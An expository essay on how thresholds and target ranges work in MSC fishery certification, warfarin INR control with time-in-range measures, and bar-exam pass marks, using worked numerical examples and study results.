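Within a principle, high scores on some indicators can make up for low scores on others. Seafood Watch (2013), a US consumer guide, gave an example of a weak fishery that could still pass under the version of the standard then in force. The fishery scores 60 for the size of its stock, for its overall plan for managing catches and for its rules for reducing them. It scores 80 for rebuilding the stock and 100 for its reference points, its data and its stock assessment. The average is exactly 80, which is enough to pass despite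 the low score for stock size.

The current version has no separate score for reference points. If stock condition and catch management still count equally, a fishery that scores 60 for its stock and 80 for rebuilding needs an average of 90 for catch management. The minimum score of 60 limits how far high scores can offset low ones, because a fishery whose stock scores below 60 cannot be certified, however good its data.

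A score of at least 60 but below 80 brings a condition. The fishery must agree on an action plan with milestones that will raise the score to 80, normally within the five-year life of the certificate. Assessors check its progress every year, and a fishery that misses the deadline can't use the label until it complies. Agnew and colleagues report that conditions on the first principle most often concern reference points and the rules for cutting catches.

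### The stock-status indicator

Assessors estimate how likely it is that a stock's size is above the point of recruitment impairment, which is the same idea as Blim. They also compare the stock's size with the size that gives MSY.

| Score | Chance that the stock is above the point of impairment | Size compared with the MSY level |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | At least 70% | No requirement |
| 80 | At least 80% | "At or fluctuating around" it |
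| 100 | At least 95% | High certainty that the stock has fluctuated around it, or been above it, in recent years |

The standard uses the probabilities to enforce a limit, the MSY level as a midpoint target, and the steps from 60 to 100 as a coarse graded score. It isn't a range requirement because it has no upper bound, so a stock far above the MSY level can score 100.

The probabilities also work as guard bands. If the assessment error follows a normal distribution, a 70% chance that the stock is above the point of impairment means that the estimate is about half a standard deviation above that point. The distance rises to 0.84 standard deviations for an 80% chance and 1.64 for a 95% chance. A stock with the lowest passing score can have a 30% chance of being below the point of impairment. The clause that the European Commission wants to delete from EU law allows a chance of less than 5%.

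For most stocks near the MSY level, the limit hardly matters. Suppose the point of impairment is at 20% of unfished size and the MSY level is at 40%. A stock estimated at 40% has at least an 80% chance of being above 20% as long as the standard deviation of the error is no more than about 24 percentage points. The more lenient requirement of a 70% chance matters for stocks that are already depleted, which can pass only with a condition.

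The 20% and 40% in this example come from the defaults MSC adopted in 2008, when it set the MSY level at 40% of unfished size and the limit at half of that. Assessors could use other values if a stock assessment supported them. The 40% default lies between the peaks of Fox's and Schaefer's curves.

For small species that many predators depend on, such as sardines and krill, MSC sets a much higher default target, 75% of unfished size. In Schaefer's model, this gives up a quarter of the maximum catch. MSC sets the target this high to protect other species, and it is well outside the range where catch barely changes with stock size. A fishery can use a lower target, down to 40%, if a credible ecosystem model or good data show that the effect on other species is small enough. For example, fishing must not change the abundance of more than 15% of the other species and groups by more than 40%.

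### How long is long enough

Whether a stock is "fluctuating around" a level depends on the period assessed, and the text of the standard does not specify how many years to use. Assessors must choose a period after considering the species' biology and recent history, and explain their choice.

The choice of averaging period can decide the result. Suppose a stock's last five yearly estimates are 46%, 44%, 41%, 37% and 33% of its unfished size. The five-year average is 40%, which matches the default MSY level, but the three-year average is 37% and the trend is downward. A longer period makes sense for a slow-growing species whose stock size changes slowly over decades. The written explanation lets outsiders check the choice.

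If nobody has estimated the stock's size, assessors can use fishing pressure instead. Under MSC's guidance, the stock can then score 80 if fishing pressure has probably been at or below FMSY for at least two generations or four years, whichever is longer. MSC defines a generation as the average age of breeding fish in an unfished stock, which is roughly 1/M plus the age at which half the fish are mature, where M is the natural death rate. For a species with M = 0.2 that matures at three, a generation is about eight years, so the fishery needs a record of 16 years.

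The guidance uses two generations because most species need about that long to recover from the point of impairment to BMSY when fished at FMSY. At 60% or 80% of FMSY, recovery may take half as long, and assessors can account for this.

### One stock at three sizes

Suppose the default values apply and scientists estimate a stock's size with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The table shows how assessors would score the stock if it had been near each size for several years.

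| Estimated size, as a share of unfished | Chance of being above 20% | Score | Result for the fishery | Yield on Schaefer's curve | Yield on Fox's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Over 99% | 80 or more | No condition | 97% of MSY | 99% of MSY |
| 27% | 92% | Between 60 and 80 | Condition | 79% of MSY | 96% of MSY |
| 22% | 66% | Below 60 | Fails | 69% of MSY | 91% of MSY |

The stock at 27% easily meets the limit for a score of 80, but it isn't near the MSY level. Rebuilding it to 42% would add only about three points of yield on Fox's curve, compared with about 18 on Schaefer's. A certifier that believed Fox would therefore have little reason to demand rebuilding to increase the catch. The better reason for rebuilding is safety, since a fall of a few percentage points could take the stock to a size at which it fails.

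When the data are worse, a stock needs a higher estimate to show that it is probably above the limit. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it needs an estimate of about 22.6% to have a 70% chance of being above the limit. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it needs about 25.2%, and the stock at 27% no longer has an 80% chance.

A fishery on the 27% stock also needs a plan to rebuild it within two generations or 20 years, whichever is shorter, although very short-lived species can have up to five years. To score 80 for rebuilding, the fishery normally needs evidence that the stock is growing, or fishing pressure that is probably below FMSY. In exceptional circumstances, MSC allows a slow-growing stock more than the usual five years to recover. It doesn't allow extra time for cuts in fishing pressure, because managers can control fishing but not how fast fish breed.

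### Whether a stock below BMSY is overfished

Agnew and colleagues list a 2012 article by Rainer Froese (Tsikliras's co-author) and Alexander Proelss among the works that criticise MSC for setting its standard too low or failing to change fisheries. The number of certified stocks judged overfished depends on the definition of overfished, and there are two common ways to interpret BMSY.

One way to use BMSY, the stock size that produces the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), is as a limit, so that every stock below it counts as overfished. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives this view some support, because it commits governments to keep stocks at, or restore them to, levels "capable of producing MSY." Some fisheries agencies also use BMSY as a limit, although most treat it as a target.

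In *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues (2012) treat BMSY, the stock size that produces the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), as a target rather than a minimum. They argue that if managers aim for BMSY, natural variation will leave the stock below it about half the time. A fishery can therefore keep its certificate when its stock drops below BMSY, provided that managers respond and the stock stays above the limit. Under FAO's guidelines for seafood labels, management targets should similarly be consistent with MSY "on average".

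The choice of definition matters a lot. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones, and their results give very different shares of "overfished" stocks:

| Definition | Certified stocks | Uncertified stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Below BMSY | 26% | 56% |
| Below half of BMSY | 9% | 27% |
| Below BMSY and fished harder than the rate that gives MSY | 9% | 28% |

Using the same stock assessments, a critic could say that a quarter of certified stocks were overfished, and a defender could say that fewer than a tenth were. How large each stock is relative to BMSY and how much stocks vary from year to year are factual questions, though the answers are uncertain. Whether to certify a stock that is temporarily below BMSY is a choice about the rule.

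Stocks will be below BMSY half the time if managers aim for BMSY, but that doesn't show that they should aim for it. A certifier could reasonably ask them to fish at 75% of FMSY instead, which reduces the catch only slightly and, in Schaefer's model, keeps the stock at an average of 62.5% of its unfished size. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the stock is then below BMSY in only about 11% of years.

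Failing a fishery after a single reading below BMSY would be much harder to justify. Managers would have to aim well outside the flat range to pass reliably, and they could still fail through bad luck.

The half-the-time argument is weakest for stocks that are below BMSY and still fished harder than the rate that gives MSY. Fishing pressure can exceed its target for a year by accident, but if it stays above the target, the stock won't recover to BMSY. Under MSC's guidance, assessors should expect fisheries in this position to start rebuilding as fast as reasonably possible.

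MSC has also had to decide what counts as an acceptable target. ICES bases its MSY advice on fishing pressure and doesn't estimate BMSY, so some assessors had accepted ICES's older "precautionary" stock size as the target. An MSC study found that this size was below BMSY for every European stock it analysed. In 2010 MSC told assessors how to interpret the requirement, and some fisheries then received lower scores and new conditions. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that a change in a standard can make a "sustainable" fishery unsustainable even if it keeps fishing the same way.

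### Comparing certified and uncertified stocks

Gutiérrez and colleagues found that 74% of certified stocks were above BMSY, compared with 44% of uncertified ones. If managers of certified stocks had aimed at BMSY, about half should have been above it, so the researchers infer that many managers aim higher. Certified stocks averaged 1.25 times BMSY, and uncertified stocks 0.87 times. Over ten years, the certified stocks grew by 46% on average and the uncertified ones by 9%.

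The 45 stocks supplied 85% of certified landings, but the comparison left out salmon, invertebrates managed in other ways and fisheries without enough data to estimate stock size. It therefore provides little evidence about small fisheries with poor data.

*Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance* (2022), a later study, used a larger database and focused on the years up to 2018. It reports that 9% of stocks linked to MSC were below their limit, compared with 26% to 33% of other stocks. The researchers counted stocks as MSC stocks even if their fisheries had lost their certificates or left the programme, because excluding these failures would have made the programme's results look better.

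Both teams included MSC staff, but most of the stock data came from an outside database, and the results go in the direction one would expect from a standard that excludes depleted stocks.

For the same reason, neither comparison shows that certification made stocks healthier. To get the label, a fishery has to show that its stock is in good condition or at least recovering. Certified stocks would therefore be healthier on average than stocks that may never have been assessed, even if certification had no effect on them.

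MSC's confidential pre-assessment strengthens this selection. Before applying publicly, a fishery can ask assessors whether it is likely to pass. By the time of Gutiérrez and colleagues' study, 447 fisheries had done so, and assessors had advised 55% of them not to proceed. The researchers had data on 25 stocks from this group, and only 16% of those were above BMSY. They concluded that certified seafood is "3–5 times less likely" to come from harmful fishing, but the higher figure comes from a comparison with this group. The ratio is about three when certified stocks are compared with uncertified stocks in general.

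The 2022 study tried to correct for selection by accounting for how likely each stock was to have a certified fishery. It still describes its results as associations, because the size of a stock affects whether its fishery gets certified. It also counted a stock as certified if any certified fishery targeted it, even a fleet taking 2% of the catch, which could hardly have rebuilt the whole stock.

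The growth of certified stocks over ten years is also weak evidence, since some of that growth may have happened before certification. A more convincing study would follow stocks before and after certification and compare them with similar stocks whose fisheries narrowly failed certification. It would also have to separate the effect of the label from the effects of new laws or better weather for young fish.

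Shoppers who only want to avoid fish from depleted stocks may not need to know the cause, because a label that correctly identifies healthy stocks is useful to them even if it has changed nothing. Shoppers who pay extra to improve fishing need stronger evidence than these studies provide.

### Suspensions, conditions and scores near 80

There is good evidence that fisheries lose the label when their stocks fall far enough. An annual audit found that the Atlantic Iberian sardine was below its limit, and its fishery's certificate was suspended from January 2012. The 2022 study identified eight overfished stocks whose fisheries had joined MSC when scientists believed fishing was within sustainable limits. Later assessments revised the stock sizes downwards, and the fisheries then lost the label.

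Suspension can't protect a stock while an error in its assessment goes undetected. Until scientists found the errors in these eight cases, shoppers were buying labelled fish from stocks that were smaller than the assessments had estimated.

A stock's prospects can also worsen after certification. In 2012, Gutiérrez and colleagues defended the certification of eastern Baltic cod, although the stock was below half of BMSY. They pointed out that its spawning stock had tripled in five years while fishing pressure had fallen by 80%. ICES now advises zero catch for this stock.

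It is harder to tell whether conditions work. Agnew and colleagues credit them with substantial improvements in many fisheries. SeaChoice (2019), a Canadian seafood campaign, describes a perception that assessors close conditions incorrectly and that the improvements don't happen. Assessors close a condition by examining the evidence and scoring the indicator again, so closing a condition depends on the same kind of judgement as setting it. Testing the perception would require comparing each condition's deadline with its closure date and checking what had changed in the fishery. SeaChoice also lists a recommendation from a 2018 review to consider making the action plans binding.

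Fisheries also have a reason to bunch just above an average score of 80, as refrigerator makers do at the ENERGY STAR requirement. Assessors might help by raising a doubtful 75 to an 80, since the fishery is their client. The comparisons of certified and uncertified stocks can't show whether this happens, because they measure stock sizes, not scores.

Even a sharp drop in the number of scores just below 80 would be hard to interpret. Fisheries that expect a 78 can stop after the confidential pre-assessment, so few such scores would become public even if every assessor were strict. Scoring stocks whether or not a fishery has applied avoids this problem. ISSF's *Global Tuna Stocks & the MSC Standard* (2024) reports fisheries scientists' scores on the first principle for all 23 of the world's major commercial tuna stocks, eleven of which passed.

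## Target ranges and performance thresholds in medicine

A treatment target is the value a doctor aims for in one patient's test results. A performance threshold is a score that the care itself must reach over a period, usually across all of a clinic's patients. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has both. Doctors adjust the dose to bring a patient's clotting test result close to 2.5, which is the treatment target. Experts also want the result to be between 2 and 3 at least 65% of the time, which is the performance threshold. A minimum number of operations per surgeon is also a performance threshold.

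A treatment target only has to suit the patient's risks. A performance threshold based on a sensible target can still cause harm, because it also affects which patients a clinic spends its time on.

### Why risk is lowest between about 2 and 3

To measure how quickly blood clots, a laboratory adds a reagent to a sample and times the clot. It then calculates the international normalised ratio (INR):

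INR = (patient's clotting time ÷ normal clotting time)^ISI

The ISI corrects for the sensitivity of the laboratory's reagent. If the ISI is 1, blood that takes 30 seconds to clot instead of the normal 12 has an INR of 2.5. People who take no anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting) have an INR of about 1.

A patient whose INR is too low can form clots that cause a stroke, and one whose INR is too high may bleed, most dangerously in the brain. As the INR rises, the risk of clots falls and the risk of bleeding grows, so the total risk barely changes in the range where the two roughly cancel. McDowell, Lawrence and colleagues (2018) found this range using data from recent trials on 21,883 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. These patients had 322 strokes caused by clots and 288 brain bleeds. The estimated combined rate was lowest at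 an INR between 2 and 2.5, and only slightly higher anywhere from 1.8 to 3.0.

Outside this range, the risks grow quickly. *Impact of Global Geographic Region on Time in Therapeutic Range* puts the turning points at 1.8 for strokes and 3.5 for brain bleeds. *Evidence-Based Management of Anticoagulant Therapy* (Holbrook, Schulman and colleagues, 2012), the American College of Chest Physicians guideline, cites a study in which the odds of a stroke were twice as high at an INR of 1.7 as at 2.0, and 3.3 times as high at 1.5. *Should Patient Characteristics Influence Target Anticoagulation Intensity for Stroke Prevention* (Singer, Chang and colleagues) studied the 9,217 patients in the ATRIA group. The guideline reports that the odds of a clot in this group were 3.7 times as high at 1.4 to 1.7 as at 2.0 to 2.5, and that there was no sign that an INR below 2 prevented brain bleeds.

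An INR below the range is probably more dangerous than one equally far above it. If 1% of patients a year have a stroke at an INR of 2.0, about 3.3% will have one at 1.5, which is 23 more per 1,000 patients. The guideline cites a finding that the risk of a brain bleed roughly doubles with each extra point of INR. If that risk is 0.3% a year at 2.5, it is about 0.4% at 3.0 and 0.6% at 3.5, so moving from 3.0 to 3.5 causes about two more brain bleeds a year per 1,000 patients. Bleeds elsewhere in the body are more common and would narrow the gap, but probably not close it, since most are less harmful than a stroke. This is a reason to aim slightly above the centre of the flat range, and the usual target of 2.5 is slightly above the centre of McDowell's range, which is 2.4.

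Adding strokes and brain bleeds together also requires judging how bad each one is. *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke* estimated that warfarin at an INR of 2 to 3 prevented 0.62 strokes and caused 0.03 brain bleeds per 100 patients each year. The net benefit is 0.59 if the two count equally and about 0.56 if a brain bleed counts double. Brain bleeds are so rare in this range that the weight given to them hardly affects the case for treatment. Below an INR of 2, the estimated net benefit was only 0.10, and the margin of error included zero.

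### Naming the range or naming 2.5

Holbrook and colleagues recommend an INR range of 2.0 to 3.0, with a target of 2.5. Of the 23 questions about anticoagulants they considered, this was one of only two on which they made a strong recommendation. The guideline from the British Committee for Standards in Haematology (BCSH) instead recommends a target INR, such as 2.5, and explains that the range generally extends 0.5 to either side. The Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises the NHS on medicines, still cited this guideline in August 2025.

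The numbers are the same, but the wording may affect how a doctor treats a patient who averages 2.1. This patient is within the range, but a doctor aiming for a target of 2.5 would consider the patient consistently a little low and might raise the dose.

BCSH advises against narrowing the range to bring patients closer to the middle, because in its view a range such as 2.0 to 2.5 leads to more blood tests but not to tighter control. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a patient's INR varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, whatever the target range. With a range of 2.0 to 3.0 and an aim of 2.5, about 79% of readings are in range. With a range of 2.0 to 2.5 and an aim of 2.25, only 47% are. More than half of the readings would then prompt a dose change or another test. The share below 2.0 would also rise, from 11% to 27%.

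*Real-World Impact of Setting a Narrow International Normalized Ratio Target Range* (2016) compared 150 older patients whose target range was 2.0 to 2.5 with 164 whose range was 2.0 to 3.0. The patients with the narrow range spent less time above 3.0 and, after adjustment for their higher underlying risk, had fewer bleeds. The two groups had similar numbers of clots and did not differ significantly in time below 2.0. However, a range of 2.0 to 2.5 is lower as well as narrower, and aiming lower would reduce time above 3.0 even if the INR varied just as much. The study therefore offers some support for a lower target in patients who bleed easily, but it doesn't contradict BCSH's claim that a narrower range fails to reduce variation. With only 314 patients, it could have missed a moderate increase in clots.

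Doctors can increase the variation by reacting to it. Suppose a patient's readings vary independently around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the doctor changes the dose after every test by enough to cancel the latest deviation. Each new reading then contains its own random deviation plus an unnecessary correction for the previous one. The variance doubles, the standard deviation rises to about 0.71, and the share of readings in range falls from 68% to 52%. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that when a patient with stable readings has a single result up to 0.5 outside the range, the doctor should keep the dose and test again within one to two weeks. They call this a weak recommendation. It works as a guard band in the patient's favour, because the doctor changes the dose only when a reading is unlikely to be due to chance.

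### The Veterans study

If doctors may aim anywhere in a range, different clinics will probably aim for different values. Rose, Berlowitz and colleagues (2012), in *INR targets and site-level anticoagulation control*, tested this using the records of 103,897 patients at 100 US Veterans Health Administration sites from October 2006 to September 2008. All the patients had an expected INR range of 2 to 3. The researchers could not see which value each doctor was aiming for, so they inferred it from each patient's average INR.

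Site averages ranged from 2.22 to 2.89. The share of patients who averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 was only 30% at some sites and 64% at others. These shares were similar from year to year, so they seem to reflect local habits rather than chance.

Rose and colleagues then compared the shares with time in range, the percentage of days on which a patient's INR is between 2 and 3. Sites where the share of patients averaging near 2.5 was 10 percentage points higher had 3.8 points more time in range, after adjustment for differences between patients. By this estimate, the gap between the sites with the lowest and highest shares corresponds to about 13 points of time in range. The researchers advise clinics seeking more time in range to aim only for 2.5.

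The study doesn't show that a clinic would gain 3.8 points by changing its aim, because nobody assigned the aims at random. A clinic that aims carefully may also follow up missed tests faster and explain the drug better to patients.

The link is also partly arithmetic. A patient whose INR averages 2.5 has the most room to vary before leaving the range, and a patient whose INR is steady is more likely to have an average close to the doctor's target. The table shows both effects for three imaginary clinics, assuming INR follows a normal distribution and each patient has 16 independent readings.

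| Clinic | Aim | Standard deviation of INR | Patients averaging 2.3 to 2.7 | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and centred | 2.5 | 0.5 | 89% | 68% |
| Steady but low | 2.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 54% |
| Erratic but centred | 2.5 | 1.0 | 58% | 38% |

The erratic clinic has the right aim, but far fewer of its patients average near 2.5 than at the steady, centred clinic. For each 10-point increase in the share of patients averaging near 2.5, time in range rises by about 9.5 points between these two clinics, but by only about 1.7 points between the low clinic and the steady, centred one. The figure of 3.8 lies between these values, which suggests that the Veterans sites differed in steadiness as well as in aim. Adjusting for patients' characteristics would remove some of the differences in steadiness, but not those caused by how well staff monitor patients.

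A gain in time in range can also overstate the benefit to patients. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a patient who averages 2.2 is between 2 and 3 for 60% of the time, compared with 68% for one who averages 2.5. But McDowell's flat range extends down to 1.8, and the same two patients are within it for 73% and 76% of the time. A patient who averages 2.8 also scores 60%, but is in the flat range for only 63% of the time. Averages of 2.2 and 2.8 therefore get the same score, although 2.2 is nearly as good as 2.5 when measured by time in the flat range.

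### Lower ranges for Dutch heart-valve patients

The best range depends on the patient. Clots form easily on mechanical heart valves, and the risk varies with the valve's design and position. Empendium's *Antithrombotic treatment in patients with mechanical prosthetic valves* includes a table of single targets adapted from a European guideline. The targets rise from 2.5 for a low-risk valve in a patient with no other risk factors to 4.0 for a high-risk valve in a patient with at least one. PCRonline's *Key updates in valvular heart disease management* reports that the 2025 European guideline still sets explicit targets by valve and patient.

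Clinics in the Netherlands used to set higher target INR ranges than international guidelines recommended. In January 2016 they lowered the range from 2.5–3.5 to 2.0–3.0 for patients with a mechanical aortic valve and no other risk factors, and from 3.0–4.0 to 2.5–3.5 for everyone else with a mechanical valve. *Anticoagulation Therapeutic Ranges and Clinical Outcomes* used this change to compare 1,607 patients who started on the higher ranges with 1,866 who started on the lower ones. The patients were treated at 17 clinics between 2013 and 2019, and most took acenocoumarol, a shorter-acting drug related to warfarin.

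Among the higher-risk patients, average time in range during the first six months was 64.5% under the old range and 54.1% under the new one, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Before 2016, the clinics accepted readings up to half a point below the official range, and the researchers scored the earlier patients by that rule. A patient with an official range of 3.0 to 4.0 counted as in range from 2.5 to 4.0, an interval 50% wider than the later one.

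This difference in scoring is large enough to explain the whole gap. If INR follows a normal distribution centred on the new range, a score of 54% implies a standard deviation of about 0.68. A patient with the same variation and a target of 3.5 would score about 70% on the old, wider interval. The researchers also think the intervals explain the gap. The variability between consecutive readings and the frequency of large dose changes, which don't depend on the interval, were similar in both groups.

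The reform was also smaller than it looks. Clinics using the old scoring rule already accepted readings as low as 2.0 or 2.5, depending on the patient. The reform kept those minimums and lowered only the highest accepted reading, by half a point.

The effects on patients' health are less certain. The hazard ratios in the table compare event rates under the lower and higher ranges after adjustment for age, illness and other differences. A ratio below 1 means fewer events under the lower range.

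| Outcome | Higher range, events per 100 patient-years | Lower range, events per 100 patient-years | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bleeding, all patients | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.79 (0.57 to 1.1) |
| Clots, aortic valve and no other risk factors | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.71 (0.38 to 1.3) |
| Clots, all other patients | 3.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 (0.94 to 1.9) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the outcomes are the same. For the higher-risk patients, the results are compatible with anything from 6% fewer clots to 90% more. The bleeding results are compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 10% increase. Half of the patients were followed for less than a year and a half, so there were too few events to determine whether the outcomes differ.

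Patients with an aortic valve and no other risk factors also died less often under the lower range, at 2.9 deaths per 100 patient-years instead of 5.1. The researchers are rightly cautious about this result, because the benefit disappeared when they counted deaths in the first week or two after patients stopped treatment or changed range. The reduction also included deaths unrelated to the heart, which a small change in INR is unlikely to prevent.

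Randomised trials are better suited to finding the edge of a flat range. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers state in advance how much worse a new treatment may be, then test whether the data rule out a larger difference. This margin is the medical equivalent of the small distance that defines a flat range. The Dutch researchers cite several trials in which lower INR ranges appeared safe for selected patients with modern valves. But a trial in patients with one type of mitral valve could not show that a range of 2.0 to 2.5 was non-inferior to 2.5 to 3.5. The evidence for lower ranges is therefore stronger for patients with simple aortic valves than for higher-risk patients.

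Results from one population may not apply to another either. In *Analysis of Anticoagulation Therapy and Anticoagulation-Related Outcomes Among Asian Patients*, patients with a mechanical aortic valve had about 3.5 times the odds of bleeding at an INR of 3.0 or more as at 2.0 to 2.5. Clots became much more likely only below 1.5, where the odds were about 2.6 times as high. The top of the standard range may therefore be too high for these patients.

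### Time in range as a performance score

Researchers usually calculate time in range with Rosendaal's method, which assumes that INR changes in a straight line between tests. If a patient's INR is 1.8 on one day and 2.8 twenty days later, it is taken to have risen by 0.05 a day and reached 2.0, the bottom of the target range, on the fourth day. The method therefore counts the patient as in range for 16 of the 20 days, or 80%, although only one of the two readings was in range.

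The score depends on when tests happen. A patient with two in-range readings twelve weeks apart scores 100%, even if the INR reached 5 in between. A clinic that retests quickly after an out-of-range reading scores better than one that waits, because an in-range second reading ends the out-of-range period sooner. This incentive is useful, since a quick retest is also good care.

Few patients would meet a requirement that every reading be in range. *Vitamin K antagonist use* cites an analysis of 9,433 patients who had taken warfarin for more than six months, in which over 90% had at least one reading below 2 and 82% had at least one above 3. The article reports that experts have suggested a minimum time in range of 65%, which patients often fail to reach. Even in three large trials, average time in range was only 62% to 65%.

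Average time in range also differs widely between clinics, from 40% to 78% in a review cited by *Center-Related Determinants of VKA Anticoagulation Quality*. Italy's federation of anticoagulation clinics has monitored its members' scores since 2009. The scores tended to rise over five years, and the median clinic reached 67.9% in 2013. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the monitoring, because there was no comparison group of similar, unmonitored clinics.

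NICE, the body that issues treatment guidance for the NHS in England, combines a minimum time in range with limits on extreme readings. Its criteria appear in *SAIL study of stroke, systemic embolism and bleeding outcomes with warfarin anticoagulation*. A patient's control is poor if any of these is true:

- Time in range is below 65%.
- Two readings within six months are below 1.5, or two are above 5.
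- Any reading is above 8.

The limits serve the same purpose as the ℮-mark's rule on very short packages. But the 65% rule still counts every day out of range equally. A patient whose INR is steady at 1.9 spends 0% of the time in range, although the combined risk of a stroke or brain bleed is only slightly above its minimum. A small dose increase could raise the score from 0% to 100% and barely change the risk. Another patient could spend 70% of the time at 2.5 and 30% at 1.6 and still pass.

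The SAIL study applied these criteria to the records of about 35,000 patients with atrial fibrillation. Strokes and other serious clots occurred at a rate of 1.01 per 100 patient-years during adequate control and 1.82 during poor control, while bleeding occurred at rates of 3.4 and 4.8. After adjustment, poor control was associated with a 69% higher risk of clots and a 40% higher risk of bleeding.

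These results show that the criteria identify patients at higher risk, but not that risk changes abruptly at 65%. If risk fell steadily as time in range increased, a threshold of 60% or 70% would also separate a riskier group from a safer one. Illness and other drugs may also explain some of the association, since they can both disturb a patient's INR and directly raise the risk of a stroke or a bleed.

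Chance also affects whether a whole clinic meets a payer's threshold. *Vitamin K antagonist use* cites figures for 40,404 Veterans patients, of whom 42% had a time in range above 70% and 23% had one below 50%. If time in range is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 21 percentage points. The standard error of a clinic's average is then about 2 points with 100 patients and about 4 with 25. A clinic whose true average is 67% would miss a 65% threshold about 17% of the time with 100 patients and about 32% of the time with 25.

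### All-or-nothing measures and graded payments

Suppose a payer rewards a clinic for each patient whose time in range is at least 65%. The clinic has 20 patients at 62% and 20 at 35%, and a nurse has time to help only one group. She could raise the first group by 4 points, to 66%, or the second by 20 points, to 55%. Helping the first group earns 20 extra payments, and helping the second earns none, even though it adds five times as much time in range. The second group is also probably at greater risk. Critics of all-or-nothing measures object to this incentive to move patients just over the threshold and neglect those far below it.

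Defenders of simple measures can reply that a yes-or-no result is easy to check and suits a yes-or-no decision. A doctor deciding whether to keep a patient on warfarin or switch to another drug needs some point at which to reconsider, and 65% is a reasonable one. Patients who move from 62% to 66% also benefit a little.

This is a good defence of using thresholds to prompt a doctor, but it is weaker for payment, because a payer doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision about each patient. It could pay for the clinic's average time in range, which would give the nurse a reason to help the patients at 35%. An average is just as easy to publish, and NICE's limits on extreme readings could catch terrible results that don't show up in the average.

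Payments based on an average usually need a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a clinic receives nothing at an average of 50%, the full payment at 70%, and a proportional amount in between. Each point in that range is worth 5% of the full payment. If the payer raises the upper threshold to 80%, clinics between 70% and 80% gain a reason to improve. But unless the payer also increases the full payment by half, the incentive weakens for clinics below 70%, because each point is now worth only 3.3% of the full payment. A clinic at 60% would also receive a third of the full payment instead of half. Few clinics would get near 80% anyway, given averages of 62% to 65% in large trials.

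The payer also has to penalise errors on both sides of the range. If it worries about bleeding, it might count only readings above 3.0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a clinic that aims at 2.5 has 16% of its readings above 3.0, and one that aims at 2.0 has only 2%. The second clinic scores far better even though half of its readings are below 2.0, where the risk of a stroke rises quickly. A one-sided measure is safe only if missing on the other side does little harm, as when a fish stock is larger than it needs to be.

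Even a two-sided average can improve without any patient's control getting better. If a clinic switches the patients whose INR fluctuates most to a drug that doesn't require INR tests, they drop out of the calculation and the average rises. Switching may well be the right treatment for them. To know whether care has improved, a payer would also have to follow those patients and count their strokes and bleeds.

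## Pass marks for licensing exams and minimum surgical volumes

A payer can replace a threshold with a graded payment, but a licensing authority usually has to give a yes or no answer, such as whether a law graduate may represent clients or a hospital may operate on the pancreas. US bar exams, which most graduates must pass to practise law, and German rules on minimum numbers of operations both set a cutoff on a scale with no obvious break.

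### How experts set a pass mark

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the bar exams that most US states use, and each state sets its own pass mark. To help states choose a mark for its new exam, NextGen, NCBE used a version of the Angoff method. In this method, experts estimate what percentage of candidates who are only just competent to practise would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the experts' average estimates for all the questions.

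Suppose three judges rate a test of three questions:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Question 2 | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Question 3 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Pass mark out of 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

On an exam with 100 similar questions, the pass mark would be 60. Judge B alone would have set it at 53, and Judge C at 67.

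Schwartz (2025), who runs NCBE's psychometrics department, describes how 84 lawyers, judges, academics and admissions officials did this for NextGen. They first agreed on what a barely competent new lawyer can do, such as basic legal research, and where that lawyer might still need guidance. They rated the multiple-choice questions, discussed the results and rated the questions again. For the written questions, they picked out real answers that just deserved to pass. Finally, they said which pass marks and failure rates they would consider reasonable, as a check against marks that were too strict or too lenient.

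If 84 judges disagreed as much as the three in the example, the standard error of their average would be only about 0.7 marks out of 100. But the average measures what experts believe about an imaginary candidate, and nobody compares how clients fare with lawyers who scored 58 and with lawyers who scored 62.

California's bar exam shows that a pass mark may be based on little evidence about outcomes. The mark was 1440 out of 2000 for about three decades. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) traces it to an older convention that 70% was a pass, and reports that the head of the State Bar told legislators there was "no good answer" for why the mark was set there. In 2017 a panel of twenty experts judged essays and other written answers, and their judgments produced a mark of 1439. Critics said that the panel had received confusing instructions and that the study left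 out the multiple-choice half of the exam. According to the State Bar of California's *California Bar Examination Studies Fact Sheet*, the Bar then offered the state's Supreme Court a choice of 1390, 1414 or 1440. The court kept 1440 at first and lowered the mark to 1390 in 2020.

### Different marks for the same exam

Most states still use NCBE's older Uniform Bar Exam, which has a maximum score of 400. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists July 2026 pass marks of 260 in Minnesota, 266 in New York, 268 in Michigan and 270 in Texas. A candidate who scored 265 passed in Minnesota but would have failed in the other three states. California sets its own exam, and its pass mark of 1390 corresponds to about 278 on the 400-point scale.

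The pass rates in this list are weak evidence of the marks' effect, because the candidates differ. Massachusetts has a higher mark than Alabama (270 versus 260) but also a higher pass rate (73% versus 52%).

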